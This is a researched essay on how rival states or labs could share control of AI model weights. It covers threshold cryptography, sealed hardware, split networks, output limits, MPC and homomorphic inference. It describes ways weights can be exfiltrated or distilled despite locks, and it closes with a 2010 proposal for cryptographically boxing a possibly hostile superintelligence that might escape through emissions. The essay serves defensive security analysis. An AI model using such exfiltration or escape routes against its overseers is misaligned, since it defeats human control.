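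A device that checks the result needs only one public key, however many keyholders there are, but the signature doesn't show which of them signed. If the parties want a record, they could each sign separately and have the device count the signatures. This is simpler and avoids distributed key generation, but the device then has to store an up-to-date list of keyholders. Separate signatures might well be the better choice for two rivals whose membership will never change.

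### Refreshing the shares

A spy might steal one government's share this year and another's in five years. Shamir suggested protecting against this by frequently replacing the polynomial with a new one that hides the same secret. The keyholders can do this without a dealer by jointly creating shares of zero and adding them to their existing shares.

In the running example, they might add the line 3x, which crosses the axis at 0. The shares 12, 0 and 5 become 15, 6 and 14, which lie on 7 + 8x. A thief who combined A's old share, 12, with C's new one, 14, would calculate the secret as 11 instead of 7. The public key stays the same, so nobody outside the group has to do anything. Benaloh and colleagues describe related protocols for adding or removing a keyholder.

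Refreshing doesn't help if a thief steals k shares between one refresh and the next. Old shares also still work with each other, since 12 and 5 still give 7, so the method relies on everyone deleting them, and no one can verify by mathematics alone that a rival has done so. Two former members of a 2-of-3 group who kept their old shares could go on signing until the group replaced the key itself.

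### How many can act, and how many can block

Under a k-of-n rule, any k keyholders can act, so the group can still function if n − k of them lose their shares. If n − k + 1 keyholders lose their shares or refuse to take part, the remaining k − 1 are too few to act. For the same reason, a thief with k − 1 shares can do nothing with them.

| Rule | Keyholders needed to act | Losses the group can survive | Keyholders needed to block | Stolen shares the group can survive |
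|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

In a group of n keyholders, the number needed to act and the number needed to block always add up to n + 1. If the group's size is fixed, any change that makes acting harder makes blocking easier. Only adding keyholders can increase protection against both loss and theft, as in going from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5. Shamir thought threshold schemes were ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", but he also warned that vetoes could paralyse a group. Keyholders can also use their vetoes as leverage in bargaining.

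Rivals aren't interchangeable as keyholders, although the table treats them that way. If two rivals add a neutral third party and adopt a 2-of-3 rule, they can still use the key after one share is lost. But either rival can also act against the other by winning over the neutral party, which is what both wanted to prevent.

A better option is probably to nest one rule inside another. The lock requires a key from each rival, and each government splits its key into five shares held by different offices, any three of which are enough to use it. Each side can then lose two shares without disabling the system, and both keep their vetoes. This protects against accidents but not against refusal, and I don't think any choice of numbers could protect against both when two parties each insist on a veto.

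Backup copies are a cruder remedy. Benaloh and colleagues describe three trustees sitting round a table, each of whom gives a copy of their key to the person on their left. Any two of them then hold all three keys, so a rule that required all three trustees (3-of-3) now requires only two (2-of-3).

### A lost key at the cryptologists' association

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) had no such margin in its 2025 election. It planned to run the vote on Helios, with a committee of three in charge (IACR, 2025). Each member was a trustee with a separate key, and Helios needed all three keys to decrypt the result. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the association's explanation that this was to prevent any two trustees from colluding.

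Voting ended on 16 November. Two trustees supplied their parts of the decryption, but the third, the cryptographer Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his key. The association called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and voided the election. According to heise online's *WTF*, Yung resigned as a trustee. Turner reports in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* that the association scheduled a new vote from 21 November to 20 December and announced a 2-of-3 threshold and clearer written procedures for trustees.

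The new rule allows for one lost key, but it also lets any two trustees collude, which the old rule was meant to prevent. A 3-of-5 rule, which a reader of Schneier's blog suggested, would have protected against both but required two more trustees. The association could repeat its election, but rivals who lost the only key to an encrypted model might have to train it again.

Benaloh and colleagues point out that if a volunteer lost a key, the public would probably blame the organiser rather than the volunteer. Organisers therefore have a reason to keep secret copies of everyone's keys. In a 2022 election in Franklin County, Idaho, the trustees used threshold key generation on devices that the authorities had given them. The election administrator then kept the devices in a safe, together with thumb drives containing copies of the keys, so one office had custody of everything even though the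 cryptography divided control among several people.

Benaloh and colleagues say that trustees should ideally bring devices and software from sources they have chosen themselves. Rival states should be more likely to do this than ordinary citizens, who rarely can, because states have their own engineers and good reason to distrust the other side's equipment.

### The key to the internet's root zone

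The internet's domain name system has used international keyholders since 2010. The system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use, and digital signatures protect its answers against forgery. These signatures form a chain back to one root key, which ICANN (2026), the American non-profit that coordinates the system, calls the "trust anchor" for checking that answers are genuine.

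ICANN manages the key through its IANA functions. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* explains that keyholders usually meet four times a year to use the root key, which signs the working keys for the following three months. The two facilities, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California, each have seven "cryptographic officers". The current officers listed in IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* come from 13 countries, including Zimbabwe, Chile and Sri Lanka. A Russian officer served from 2010 to 2023. Officers cannot be directly affiliated with ICANN, its subsidiary that operates the key, or Verisign, which handles the working keys.

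At a ceremony, the officers use their physical keys to open safe deposit boxes containing smartcards. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of the seven officers to insert their cards, one at a time, into a sealed device that holds the root key. The device is never connected to a network and can destroy the key if it detects tampering, according to an officer's account, APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). IANA also broadcasts the ceremonies live.

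The policy sets the PIN on every smartcard to 11223344 and prints it in a public document. The protection comes from the cards, the safes and the witnesses, and the PIN, unlike the Minuteman's eight zeros, is not treated as a safeguard.

The root key is stored whole inside the sealed hardware rather than split, and the 3-of-7 rule controls only whether the hardware will use it. Someone who could break into the hardware without triggering its defences wouldn't need the officers. Secret sharing protects the backups. Seven other people, from six countries including China and the United States, each hold a share of the key that encrypts the backups, and any five of them can restore that key. They can't misuse the shares on their own, because the encrypted backups stay inside the facilities.

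These seven must prove once a year that they still have their shares. A check like this can reveal a lost share while there is still time to replace it. *Trusted Community Representative Roles* also asks both groups to be ready to travel to an emergency ceremony at two or three days' notice.

Keyholders who stopped attending ceremonies could not shut the system down immediately. Under the normal rules, no signature made with the root key can expire more than 180 days in the future, so existing signatures would run out within about six months. In April 2020, during the pandemic, IANA relaxed its policy to allow extra signatures in an emergency, and a ceremony later that month signed keys for the next three quarters instead of one. This kept the internet's signatures valid while travel was difficult, but it also meant the keyholders' consent was not needed again until 2021. Rivals who stockpiled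 permissions for an AI system would likewise lose some of their power to stop it.

Replacing the root key is much slower than refreshing shares, because computers all over the world must first learn the new public key. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, write that the first replacement, planned for 2017, happened a year late because of confusing data about which systems were ready. In April 2024, IANA generated the next key to enter service, which took over on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) relays ICANN's statement that the change went to plan, although ICANN was still assessing reports that some systems were affected.

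## Can model weights be locked so that no single party can take them?

Splitting a signing key works well because nobody ever has to put the key back together. Model weights are harder to protect because chips normally have to read them to run the model, and computing on encrypted weights is far slower. So at some point a machine holds the readable weights, and whoever controls it may be able to copy them.

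A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up 1 terabyte. They would fit on a portable drive, and a link carrying 1 gigabit per second could send them out in about 2.2 hours. One lapse can therefore defeat the lock for good, and the risk begins during training. If one party trains the model and locks it afterwards, the others have only its word that it kept no copy.

### Encrypting the file under a split key

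The simplest method uses threshold decryption, much like the voting systems that Benaloh and colleagues reviewed:

1. A computer picks a random file key and encrypts the weights with it.
2. It encrypts the file key with the keyholders' joint public key, then erases the file key and the readable weights.
3. To use the model, k keyholders each compute part of the decryption with their shares. Together, these parts reveal the file key.
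4. A computer decrypts the weights and loads them into its chips' memory.

The keyholders work only on the file key, which is a few dozen bytes long, so their work doesn't increase with the size of the model.

This protects the weights in storage. Someone who steals a disk or a backup gets nothing useful, and neither does a keyholder acting alone. Encrypting stored models is fairly ordinary security practice. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* lists it among the mechanisms in a specification from ETSI, a European standards body.

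The protection ends at step 4. Suppose that A's data centre runs the model and B approves one day's use. A's administrators can copy the decrypted weights that day and never need B's key again, so B has in effect consented to every later use as well. Refreshing the shares won't help, because A no longer depends on them.

A developer might try to build the permission check into the model, so that the model answers only when a prompt comes with a valid signature. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) explain in *OML* that a user who has the files can find a simple check and delete it. To prevent this, the check would have to be so entangled with the model's calculations that removing it ruined the model. They prove that this is possible if indistinguishability obfuscation, a very strong form of program scrambling, exists for the type of model in question, but they expect the full idea to need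 years of research.

### Releasing the key to sealed hardware

The second method tries to keep the weights from the people who run the computer. Sealed hardware, also called a trusted execution environment, is a chip or enclosure meant to keep its contents secret even from its owner. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about what it is and which software it runs. The keyholders could use both features like this:

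1. They agree on the exact program that may handle the weights and record its hash.
2. They send the chip a random number. The chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash, the random number and a newly made public key, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old statement.
3. Each keyholder checks the signature and the hash. To consent, it computes its part of the decryption and encrypts the result with the chip's new public key.
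4. Once the chip has k parts, it recovers the file key, decrypts the weights in its protected memory and runs the program.
5. The chip encrypts everything it sends out except approved outputs, such as answers to prompts. If it restarts, it loses the file key and has to ask again.

The whole file key now exists only inside the chip, and B's consent lasts for one session instead of forever. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a design that would also cover training. The processor attached to each AI chip would encrypt the weights before they left the enclosure, possibly so that only certain other approved devices could decrypt them. A leading developer could then install its model in a rival state's data centre, where the rival could use it privately but could not copy it or remove its safeguards. In the version described, the rival's access would be irrevocable,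 which would reassure the rival that nobody could cut it off but would leave the developer without a stop key.

An attestation shows that a chip is running the approved program, but this is reassuring only if the program itself stops the weights from leaking. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) warn of "composition attacks", which combine individually authorised operations to extract data. For example, one operation might copy a block of weights into a temporary store and another might export that store as ordinary output. Thiergart and colleagues say that current chips lack mechanisms to prevent this, but they see promise in permitting only fixed bundles of operations that have been verified both separately and in combination.

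The keyholders also have to approve each software update, because a party that could update the software on its own could write a version that extracts the weights.

Current chips have further gaps. On Nvidia's Blackwell, a recent AI chip, memory isolation and code checking depend on a separate general-purpose processor, according to Thiergart and colleagues. Commercial vendors also exclude physical attacks from the threats they defend against, a serious omission if the chip is in a rival's building. Even so, this method is the most promising of the three for a model that both sides want to use heavily, because it adds a lock without changing how the model works.

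### Giving each party a different part of the network

A neural network is a series of layers, each of which passes its results to the next. In the third method, A might hold the first half of the layers and B the second half:

1. A runs a prompt through its layers and sends the resulting numbers, called activations, to B.
2. B runs them through its own layers, which produce the next token (a word or part of a word).
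3. B sends the token back to A, and they repeat the process until the answer is complete.

Neither party has the whole model, and either can stop it by refusing to run its half. Each token requires a round trip between A and B, which slows the output. If a round trip takes a tenth of a second, one conversation can produce at most ten tokens a second, although the parties could run many conversations at once.

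Splitting a network in half is also much less secure than splitting a key, because A holds half of the trained weights and could try to train a replacement for the rest.

The company Pluralis Research has done the most relevant work on split models, though for a rather different purpose. It wants many strangers to train and run a model together over the internet without any of them being able to take the whole model. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, consider a participant who keeps leaving and rejoining under new names, collecting a different part each time. Their defence is to keep changing the parts so that parts collected at different times don't work together.

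As a simplified example with single numbers, suppose the last step in A's part multiplies by 6 and the first step in B's part multiplies by 5, so together they multiply by 30. The parties pick a random number, say 2. A multiplies its weight by 2 and B divides its weight by 2, giving 12 and 2.5, which still multiply to 30. Next time they pick 4, which changes the 12 to 48 and the 2.5 to 0.625. A thief who combines A's weight from after the first change with B's from after the second gets 12 × 0.625 = 7.5 instead of 30.

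In a real model, the random number is a large matrix and B uses its inverse. For Llama 3.2 1B, the matrix has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, or about 4.2 million entries. The participants are supposed to discard each matrix after using it. To combine parts stolen at different times, a thief would need the product of all the matrices used in between.

Long and colleagues estimate the thief's chances from the fraction p of all computers that the thief controls, the number R of copies of each part, and the number S of parts. Without the defence, the probability of collecting every part within T time steps is roughly (pRT)ˢ. With it, the probability falls to about (T − 2)(3pR)ˢ. For example, if a thief controls 1 percent of the computers and the model has 20 parts with 10 copies each, the thief would probably have the full set after about ten steps without the defence. With the defence and changes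 every 30 seconds, the chance of success over a year would be about 1 in 27,000.

In small tests, Long and colleagues applied 10,000 changes to two language models, with about half a billion and one billion weights, and found almost no effect on how well the models predicted text. Making changes every 30 seconds slowed the larger model by about 3 percent and increased its GPU memory use by 10 percent. They also trained three sizes of GPT-2, an older and smaller type of model, and the method made almost no difference to the results. All the tests were simulations on single machines, so they don't show how the method would perform over real networks.

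They also tried to repair a stolen model by joining mismatched parts of the one-billion-weight model. The joined model at first predicted text about as badly as a network with random weights. Training it back to a set standard took at least 60 percent of the computation needed to reach that standard from scratch.

We can infer little about rivals from that figure, because the thief in the experiment had collected every part. A rival without B's half would have to build a substitute without ever having seen the original. But its own half would be intact, and every joint session would give it more examples of the inputs and outputs of B's half, which is the data it would need to train the substitute. How much training this would take is unknown, and it might well be less than 60 percent.

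The changing matrices wouldn't help much between two permanent keyholders either. A takes part in every change, so it could secretly keep the matrices instead of discarding them. If A's spies then stole a copy of B's half from any point in time, A could adjust its own half to match. Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest and that no attacker has more than a small fraction of the computers, and neither assumption is safe with only two participants.

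Splitting the network also makes it vulnerable to loss, because if B deletes its half, A's half is useless. Copies would help, as they do with keys, but if three parties each held two parts of a three-part model, each would have two-thirds of the weights and would need to rebuild only the remaining third.

### Limits on outgoing data

Whichever method the parties choose, they can also restrict how fast data leaves the building. Model weights are far larger than answers, so a slow link can carry the answers but make it impractical to send out the weights. The figures in the table are for a 1-terabyte model and six bytes per word.

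| Outgoing limit | Time to copy the weights | Words per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 21 million |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 21,000 |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 2,100 |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years | 210 |

The limit has to cover all outgoing links combined. A thief could shorten these times by compressing the weights. Storing each weight in half a byte would halve the times, but would reduce the model's quality somewhat.

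Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if attackers have taken over the software undetected. Their draft standard would place the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated networks each confined to a single site. Anything too large for the outgoing link would have to travel on encrypted physical media. They acknowledge that this could make training one model across several sites infeasible, and mention daily exchanges of drives as a speculative workaround. The draft also forbids direct network links between enclaves, so it would rule out a model split between data centres in two countries.

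The limit works only if the people guarding it are trustworthy. If the data centre is in A's territory, A could install a second cable or carry a drive out of the building, so B would also want the weights to stay encrypted whenever they are outside sealed hardware. The limit would then be a second defence in case the approved software had a flaw.

### What laboratories do now

AI companies already use a form of joint authorisation for weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes measures the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get approval from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic also introduced limits on outgoing data, which it called preliminary. It expected to eventually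 lower them enough that even an attacker deep inside its systems would struggle to remove the weights before being detected.

These measures are meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and untargeted attacks by states, among other threats. Anthropic excluded states that specifically target the company and "sophisticated insiders", a category that includes anyone who can request temporary access to systems that process the weights. The second approval therefore makes a hijacked account less dangerous, but Anthropic did not claim that it would stop a determined employee who can request access. Both exclusions would apply to an arrangement between rivals, where every keyholder is an insider working for a foreign state.

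Anthropic has since reorganised the policy behind these protections. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July has chapters on a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review. The first risk report has appendices on the ASL-3 protections and on the security of model weights.

A common yardstick for stronger protection comes from a 2024 report that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote for RAND, an American research organisation. The report defines five security levels. It also lists 38 distinct ways to attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company. The highest level, SL5, should plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the world's most capable cyber powers. Thiergart and colleagues compare such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They wrote their draft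 for a task force that wants laboratories to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

The draft requires two people to authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models and suggests enforcing this by splitting cryptographic secrets between them. All code would have to be tested and signed before it ran inside a weight enclave, so nobody could write and run code there interactively. Both rules would suit a jointly held model, but in the draft one company appoints all the keyholders.

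RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) gives a more optimistic view of what is possible now. It presents an SL5 design for running finished models, with devices that let data flow only one way, and says that proven technologies are enough to build it. The design imposes severe restrictions, including fixed software and little connectivity, and RAND recommends it mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Those restrictions might be tolerable for a jointly held model that the parties used only for a few important tasks, but would be a poor fit for one meant to support two economies.

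### Distillation

A party can also get much of a model's value without taking its weights. In distillation, it sends the locked model many prompts, saves the answers and trains a new model to imitate them. The new model may be worse than the original, especially on tasks the prompts didn't cover, but the party can run it without anyone else's key.

Cheng and colleagues prove that no permission scheme can be perfectly secure against an opponent with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers. They also estimate how many answers are enough. With N answers to randomly chosen prompts, an imitator can succeed with probability at least 1 − δ once

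N ≥ C(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Here d measures the complexity of the family of models, ε is the average squared error the imitator accepts, and C is a constant. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many answers. The result assumes that the imitator can find the best-fitting model in a family that includes the original. It shows that enough answers contain the information needed to imitate the model, but finding the best-fitting model might still take more computation than a real imitator can manage.

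Limits on outgoing data protect much less here, because the stolen material is the output that the limits are designed to let through. At 100 kilobits per second, copying the weights would take two and a half years, but the same link could carry about 394 gigabytes of answers a year, or roughly 100 billion tokens at four bytes each. That is about 50 times as much text as Long and colleagues used for each of their GPT-2 training runs, although training a frontier model takes far more text.

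The keyholders could ration answers, log every prompt, or allow only short outputs such as a yes or no. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by removing a model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. This would probably hinder distillation too, since an imitator could learn from the reasoning how the model reached its answer. All these measures make the model less useful to the parties who built it. They also work only if the keyholders control each use, because a party with unrestricted private access could collect answers indefinitely.

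Know-how is even harder to lock up than weights. RAND points out in a follow-up to its work on weights that they can stay in one secure place, while the techniques behind AI progress are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise. Engineers who helped train a jointly held model would go home knowing a good deal about how to train another.

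## Can rivals run or train a model that none of them can read?

Sealed hardware hides the weights from the people around it, but the chip still works on a readable copy. Two kinds of cryptography avoid making that copy. In multiparty computation (MPC), the keyholders run the model while its weights stay split among them. In homomorphic encryption, one party runs the model on encrypted numbers that it cannot decrypt alone. Researchers have used both to run language models with 7 or 8 billion weights, but hundreds or thousands of times more slowly than usual. Most of these researchers wanted to hide a user's prompt from the company running the model, so their systems don't always hide the weights too.

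### Computing on split numbers

MPC starts by splitting every secret number into shares that look random but add up to it. Suppose that A and B want to multiply one of the model's weights, x = 3, by an input, y = 5, without either of them learning x or y. Working modulo 17 again, they hold these shares:

| Number | A's share | B's share | Total, modulo 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 11 | 9 | 3 |
| y | 14 | 8 | 5 |
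| a | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| b | 9 | 14 | 6 |
| c | 4 | 8 | 12 |

A and B can add x and y without exchanging any messages. A adds its shares of x and y to get 25, which leaves remainder 8 when divided by 17. B adds its own shares to get 17, which leaves remainder 0. These remainders are valid shares of the sum, 8.

Multiplying is harder. The product xy includes A's share of x times B's share of y, which neither party can work out without seeing the other's share. The usual solution, which Donald Beaver published in 1991, uses a triple of numbers prepared in advance: two random numbers, here a = 2 and b = 6, and their product, c = 12. A and B hold shares of all three but don't know their values. *SecureRouter* (2026) describes the method as part of a system for private inference. It works like this:

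1. Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of x and sends the result to the other. A sends 4 and B sends 14, so both learn that x − a = 1.
2. They do the same with y and b. A sends 5 and B sends 11, so y − b = 16.
3. Since x = a + 1 and y = b + 16, the product xy equals c + 1 × b + 16 × a + 16. A calculates this with its own shares: 4 + 9 + 112 + 16 = 141, which leaves remainder 5. B leaves out the final 16, so that it counts only once, and gets 8 + 14 + 192 = 214, which leaves 10.
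4. The new shares, 5 and 10, add up to 15, which is 3 × 5. In a longer calculation, A and B would keep these shares private and use them in the next step.

No one can learn anything about x and y from the differences 1 and 16, because a and b are random. But A and B can use each triple only once. If they hid two secrets with the same a, anyone could subtract one published difference from the other and learn how far apart the secrets were.

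Whoever prepares the triple knows a and could calculate x after seeing the first difference. Two rivals would therefore have to find a dealer that each trusts not to help the other, or make the triples together, which is slower.

MPC suits joint control in two ways. A's shares of the weights are random numbers that reveal nothing about the model, whereas holding half of the layers would help A rebuild the rest. A and B also both have to take part in every multiplication of secret numbers, so each has a built-in stop key and can halt the model at any moment by ceasing to reply.

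### Why language models are expensive under MPC

A language model does roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, so a model with 7 billion weights does about 7 billion. If A and B did these one at a time, each party would send two 8-byte differences per multiplication, or 112 gigabytes per token. In practice, systems avoid most of this traffic by treating each matrix multiplication as one operation.

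Other steps are difficult because they aren't made of sums and products. One of these is softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive fractions that add up to 1. The model uses it to decide how much each earlier token should influence the next one. Softmax raises the number e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *PUMA*, replaced these operations with ones that MPC can handle:

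1. The parties find the largest score and subtract it from every score, so that none is above zero.
2. For each resulting number x, they calculate (1 + x/32)³² instead of eˣ. This takes five squarings in a row. If x is below −14, they use zero.
3. They calculate 1 divided by the total once, then multiply every entry by it, which avoids a separate division for each entry.

For x = −1, the substitute gives 0.362, while the true value is 0.368. Dong and colleagues found that their approximations had almost no effect on accuracy. But even finding the largest score takes many rounds of messages, because neither party can see which of two split numbers is larger.

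The number of exchanges matters because each one has to finish before the next can start. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) projects how long BERT-base, an older language model with about 110 million weights, would take to process 128 tokens over two networks. Its figures imply about 1,100 exchanges in sequence. With a round trip of half a millisecond, typical of machines in the same building, they would add about half a second of waiting. With a round trip of a tenth of a second, as between distant countries, they would add nearly two minutes.

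Rivals could avoid the delay by putting their machines side by side, but one of them would then have to keep its shares in a building the other might control.

### Homomorphic encryption with a shared key

Homomorphic encryption needs far fewer messages, because one party does all the computing. A simple version uses the same kind of key pair as the signatures described earlier, with a secret key s and a public key K = gˢ. To encrypt a number m, someone picks a random r and publishes the pair gʳ and gᵐ × Kʳ. A computer can add two encrypted numbers without being able to read them by multiplying their pairs entry by entry. The exponents add, so the result is an encryption of the sum.

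Two keyholders can split the secret key s so that A holds a, B holds b, and s = a + b. To decrypt, A raises the first entry of the pair to the power a, and B raises it to the power b. Dividing the second entry by both results leaves gᵐ, from which they can look up m if it is small. Neither can decrypt alone. With Shamir's shares, any k of n keyholders can decrypt in the same way.

This version can only add. In 2009, the cryptographer Craig Gentry found the first fully homomorphic encryption scheme, which allows any calculation, including multiplication. It hides each message with a small random error. In a simplified version, every message is a multiple of 100 and the error is 3, so rounding to the nearest 100 removes the error. But errors grow as the computer adds and multiplies, and once they exceed 50, rounding gives the wrong answer.

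The computer has to refresh its encrypted numbers before that happens, using a slow procedure called bootstrapping, which a language model needs many times. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one bootstrap took 18.8 milliseconds on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre AI chip.

In the threshold version, rivals would run a model as follows:

1. They jointly generate a public key, so that nobody ever holds the secret key, and use it to encrypt the weights.
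2. A runs the model on the encrypted weights and an encrypted prompt. The answer comes out encrypted too.
3. A sends the encrypted answer to the other keyholders. Each one that consents computes its part of the decryption, and adds a little random noise so that the result doesn't give away its share of the key.
4. Any k parts together reveal the answer.

B must consent to each answer separately, as under MPC, but B cannot stop A from computing. A could run the model as much as it wanted, or even train it further, but could not read any of the results without B's help.

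The arrangement also puts B at risk, because the key that decrypts answers also decrypts weights. A could send B an encrypted block of weights and claim it was an answer. B wouldn't recognise the block if A first added an encryption of zero to it, which changes the ciphertext but not the contents. If B then helped decrypt it, A would get part of the model.

B could protect itself by repeating the whole calculation, since the same steps on the same encrypted numbers should give the same result, but this would double the computation. It could instead demand a cryptographic proof that A ran the agreed program, but such proofs also require a lot of computation for calculations of this size.

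### What it costs to run a model

In 2023, PUMA became the first system to run a model with 7 billion weights under MPC. *Comet* (2025) measured private inference on a slower network and found that communication took up more than 90 percent of the time. Progress with homomorphic encryption has been especially fast. *Cerium* (2025) cut the time to run BERT-base on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, from 602 seconds to 66, and You and colleagues have since cut it to about 25 seconds. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides code for running one of Meta's Llama models.

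| Source | Method and model | Machines | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | MPC, LLaMA-7B | Three servers without GPUs, 0.1 ms round trip | 8-token prompt, 1 token of output | 200 seconds |
| *Comet* | MPC, Llama2-7B | Servers linked at 5 gigabits per second | 512-token prompt, 16 tokens of output | Over 60 minutes |
| Ma and colleagues | MPC, LLaMA-7B | Two parties, one GPU each | One pass over 64 tokens | 8.9 seconds |
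| Fan and colleagues | Homomorphic, Llama-3-8B | One H100 | One pass over 128 tokens | 366 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Homomorphic, Llama-3-8B | Eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | One pass over 128 tokens | 21.6 seconds |

One pass over the prompt produces the first token of an answer. At Ma and colleagues' speed, an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about two and a half hours, and a model that reasoned for 100,000 tokens before answering would need more than ten days. These figures are rough, because later tokens may take less time than the first if the system saves and reuses earlier computations.

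Ma and colleagues' time also excludes preparation. Each pass uses 134 gigabytes of random material, which plays much the same role as the triples. Generating it took only 5 seconds, but sending it over a 1-gigabit-per-second link would take about 18 minutes. Ma and colleagues also assume by default that the weights are public, which makes the matrix multiplications much easier because each party can do them on its own shares.

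The homomorphic results also understate how long it would take to run a model that no rival can read, because in Fan and colleagues' system the server can read the weights and a single client holds the key. Splitting that key would mostly add work at the beginning and end, so it might not slow the system much. Encrypting the weights would slow it more, because multiplying two encrypted numbers takes longer than multiplying an encrypted number by a readable one.

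*SpliTEE* (2026), which tested two models with 3 or 4 billion weights, allows a rough comparison with ordinary inference. The larger model took almost 83 seconds to produce 800 tokens on a sealed general-purpose processor, about 14 times slower on average than an ordinary GPU. This suggests the GPU needed less than 10 milliseconds per token. A model twice the size might need 15 milliseconds on the GPU. Ma and colleagues' system would then be about 600 times slower than ordinary inference, and the system from You and colleagues would be about 1,400 times slower, even with eight GPUs. The chips and tasks differ, so these ratios could easily be a few times too high or too low.

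Sealed hardware is much faster. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found that switching on the H100's sealed mode reduced its throughput by 4 to 8 percent. Rivals would prefer a system hundreds of times slower only if they strongly distrusted the chip's maker or the chip's resistance to physical attack.

The choice is harder for large models. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to secure AI services, most tests of cryptographic inference stop at models the size of BERT. A trillion-weight model that used all its weights would need more than 100 times as much computation per token as the Llama models in the table. Adding keyholders also slows MPC. In *Federated Inference* (2026), going from two parties to five raised the time for very small networks from under a second to several seconds, even without network delay.

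Using more GPUs helps, but with diminishing returns. Eight GPUs made the system built by You and colleagues only about four times as fast as one GPU did, because many steps have to wait for earlier ones. Two governments might accept waiting a few hours for an answer if they wanted to ask a few important questions of a model that neither could steal. That delay would make a model useless for writing software or running laboratories all day.

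### When a party breaks the rules

Dong and colleagues assume that at most one of their three servers is dishonest, and that even this one follows the protocol while trying to learn what it can. Ma and colleagues assume the same of their two servers. This assumption may be reasonable for two cloud companies with contracts and reputations to protect, but it describes rival states poorly. In PUMA, any two of the three servers could also combine their shares and read the whole model, so a rival running one server would only need to persuade the operator of one other.

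A party that broke the rules could corrupt the results. In the worked example, A could add 1 to its share of the product, turning 15 into 16, and B wouldn't notice. The standard defence gives every split number a tag, which is the number times a secret multiplier that is itself split between the parties. If the multiplier were 7, the tag for 15 would be 105, which leaves remainder 3 when divided by 17. To change 15 to 16 undetected, A would also have to add 7 to the tag. Since A doesn't know the multiplier, it has about a 1 in 17 chance of guessing correctly. Real systems use numbers so large that a correct guess is extremely unlikely.

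Tags add work to every step, and most of the fast results don't include them. Tags also don't stop a party from quitting after it learns the answer but before the other side receives its part.

### Training

Training under MPC is at a much earlier stage than inference. Researchers have trained small neural networks this way for years, but there seems to be no published example of a full language model trained from scratch this way. If training slowed down by the same factor of 600 as inference, a three-month training run would take 150 years.

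Approximation errors also do more harm in training than in inference. *VeilTune* (2026) examined a training step built from the standard approximations in general-purpose MPC software. One of these, for the inverse square root, is accurate only for numbers between about 0.1 and 100. But some values inside language models exceed 100, and almost all the values that Adam, a common training method, feeds into this function are below 0.1. A bad approximation during inference spoils one answer, but during training the error enters the record that Adam keeps of earlier steps and distorts every later update.

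Existing work therefore changes only a small part of a model. VeilTune trains adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to a public model. *PriFFT* (2025) trains only the final layers of models with up to 355 million weights. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) adjusts the prompt instead of the model's weights.

Rivals could use adapters to lock one valuable skill, for example by jointly training an adapter for biological research. Each side could still use the underlying model freely and train its own adapter in private. This is a reasonable compromise if the danger lies mainly in the secret data used to train the joint adapter. If the rivals fear the underlying model itself, they need another way to lock it.

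### Two early proposals for encrypted AI

People interested in AI safety proposed running AI systems under homomorphic encryption long before anyone could run a useful model that way. They were worried about the AI itself more than about rivals. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), Paul Christiano, who later became a prominent AI safety researcher, asked how people could get help from a superintelligence that might want to destroy them. Cutting off its network connection might not be enough, since a computer also gives off heat and radio waves, and it is hard to say what a superintelligence could do with them. He suggested this procedure:

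1. Encrypt the AI's program and run it in encrypted form, well away from the secret key.
2. Ask it to design a second AI that is provably friendly to people. When it has written its answer, still encrypted, destroy it.
3. Run a checking program on the encrypted answer, and decrypt only the verdict, which is a single bit.
4. If the answer passes, run the second AI in encrypted form and decrypt only what it produces.

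Christiano argued that the encryption itself would make the box secure. If the AI could affect its surroundings in any way a computer could detect, an observer could use those effects to tell it apart from a harmless program running under the same encryption, which would amount to breaking the encryption. He recognised that calculations involving the secret key might leak it, for example through radiation, and suggested doing them on a quantum computer or even shredding the key.

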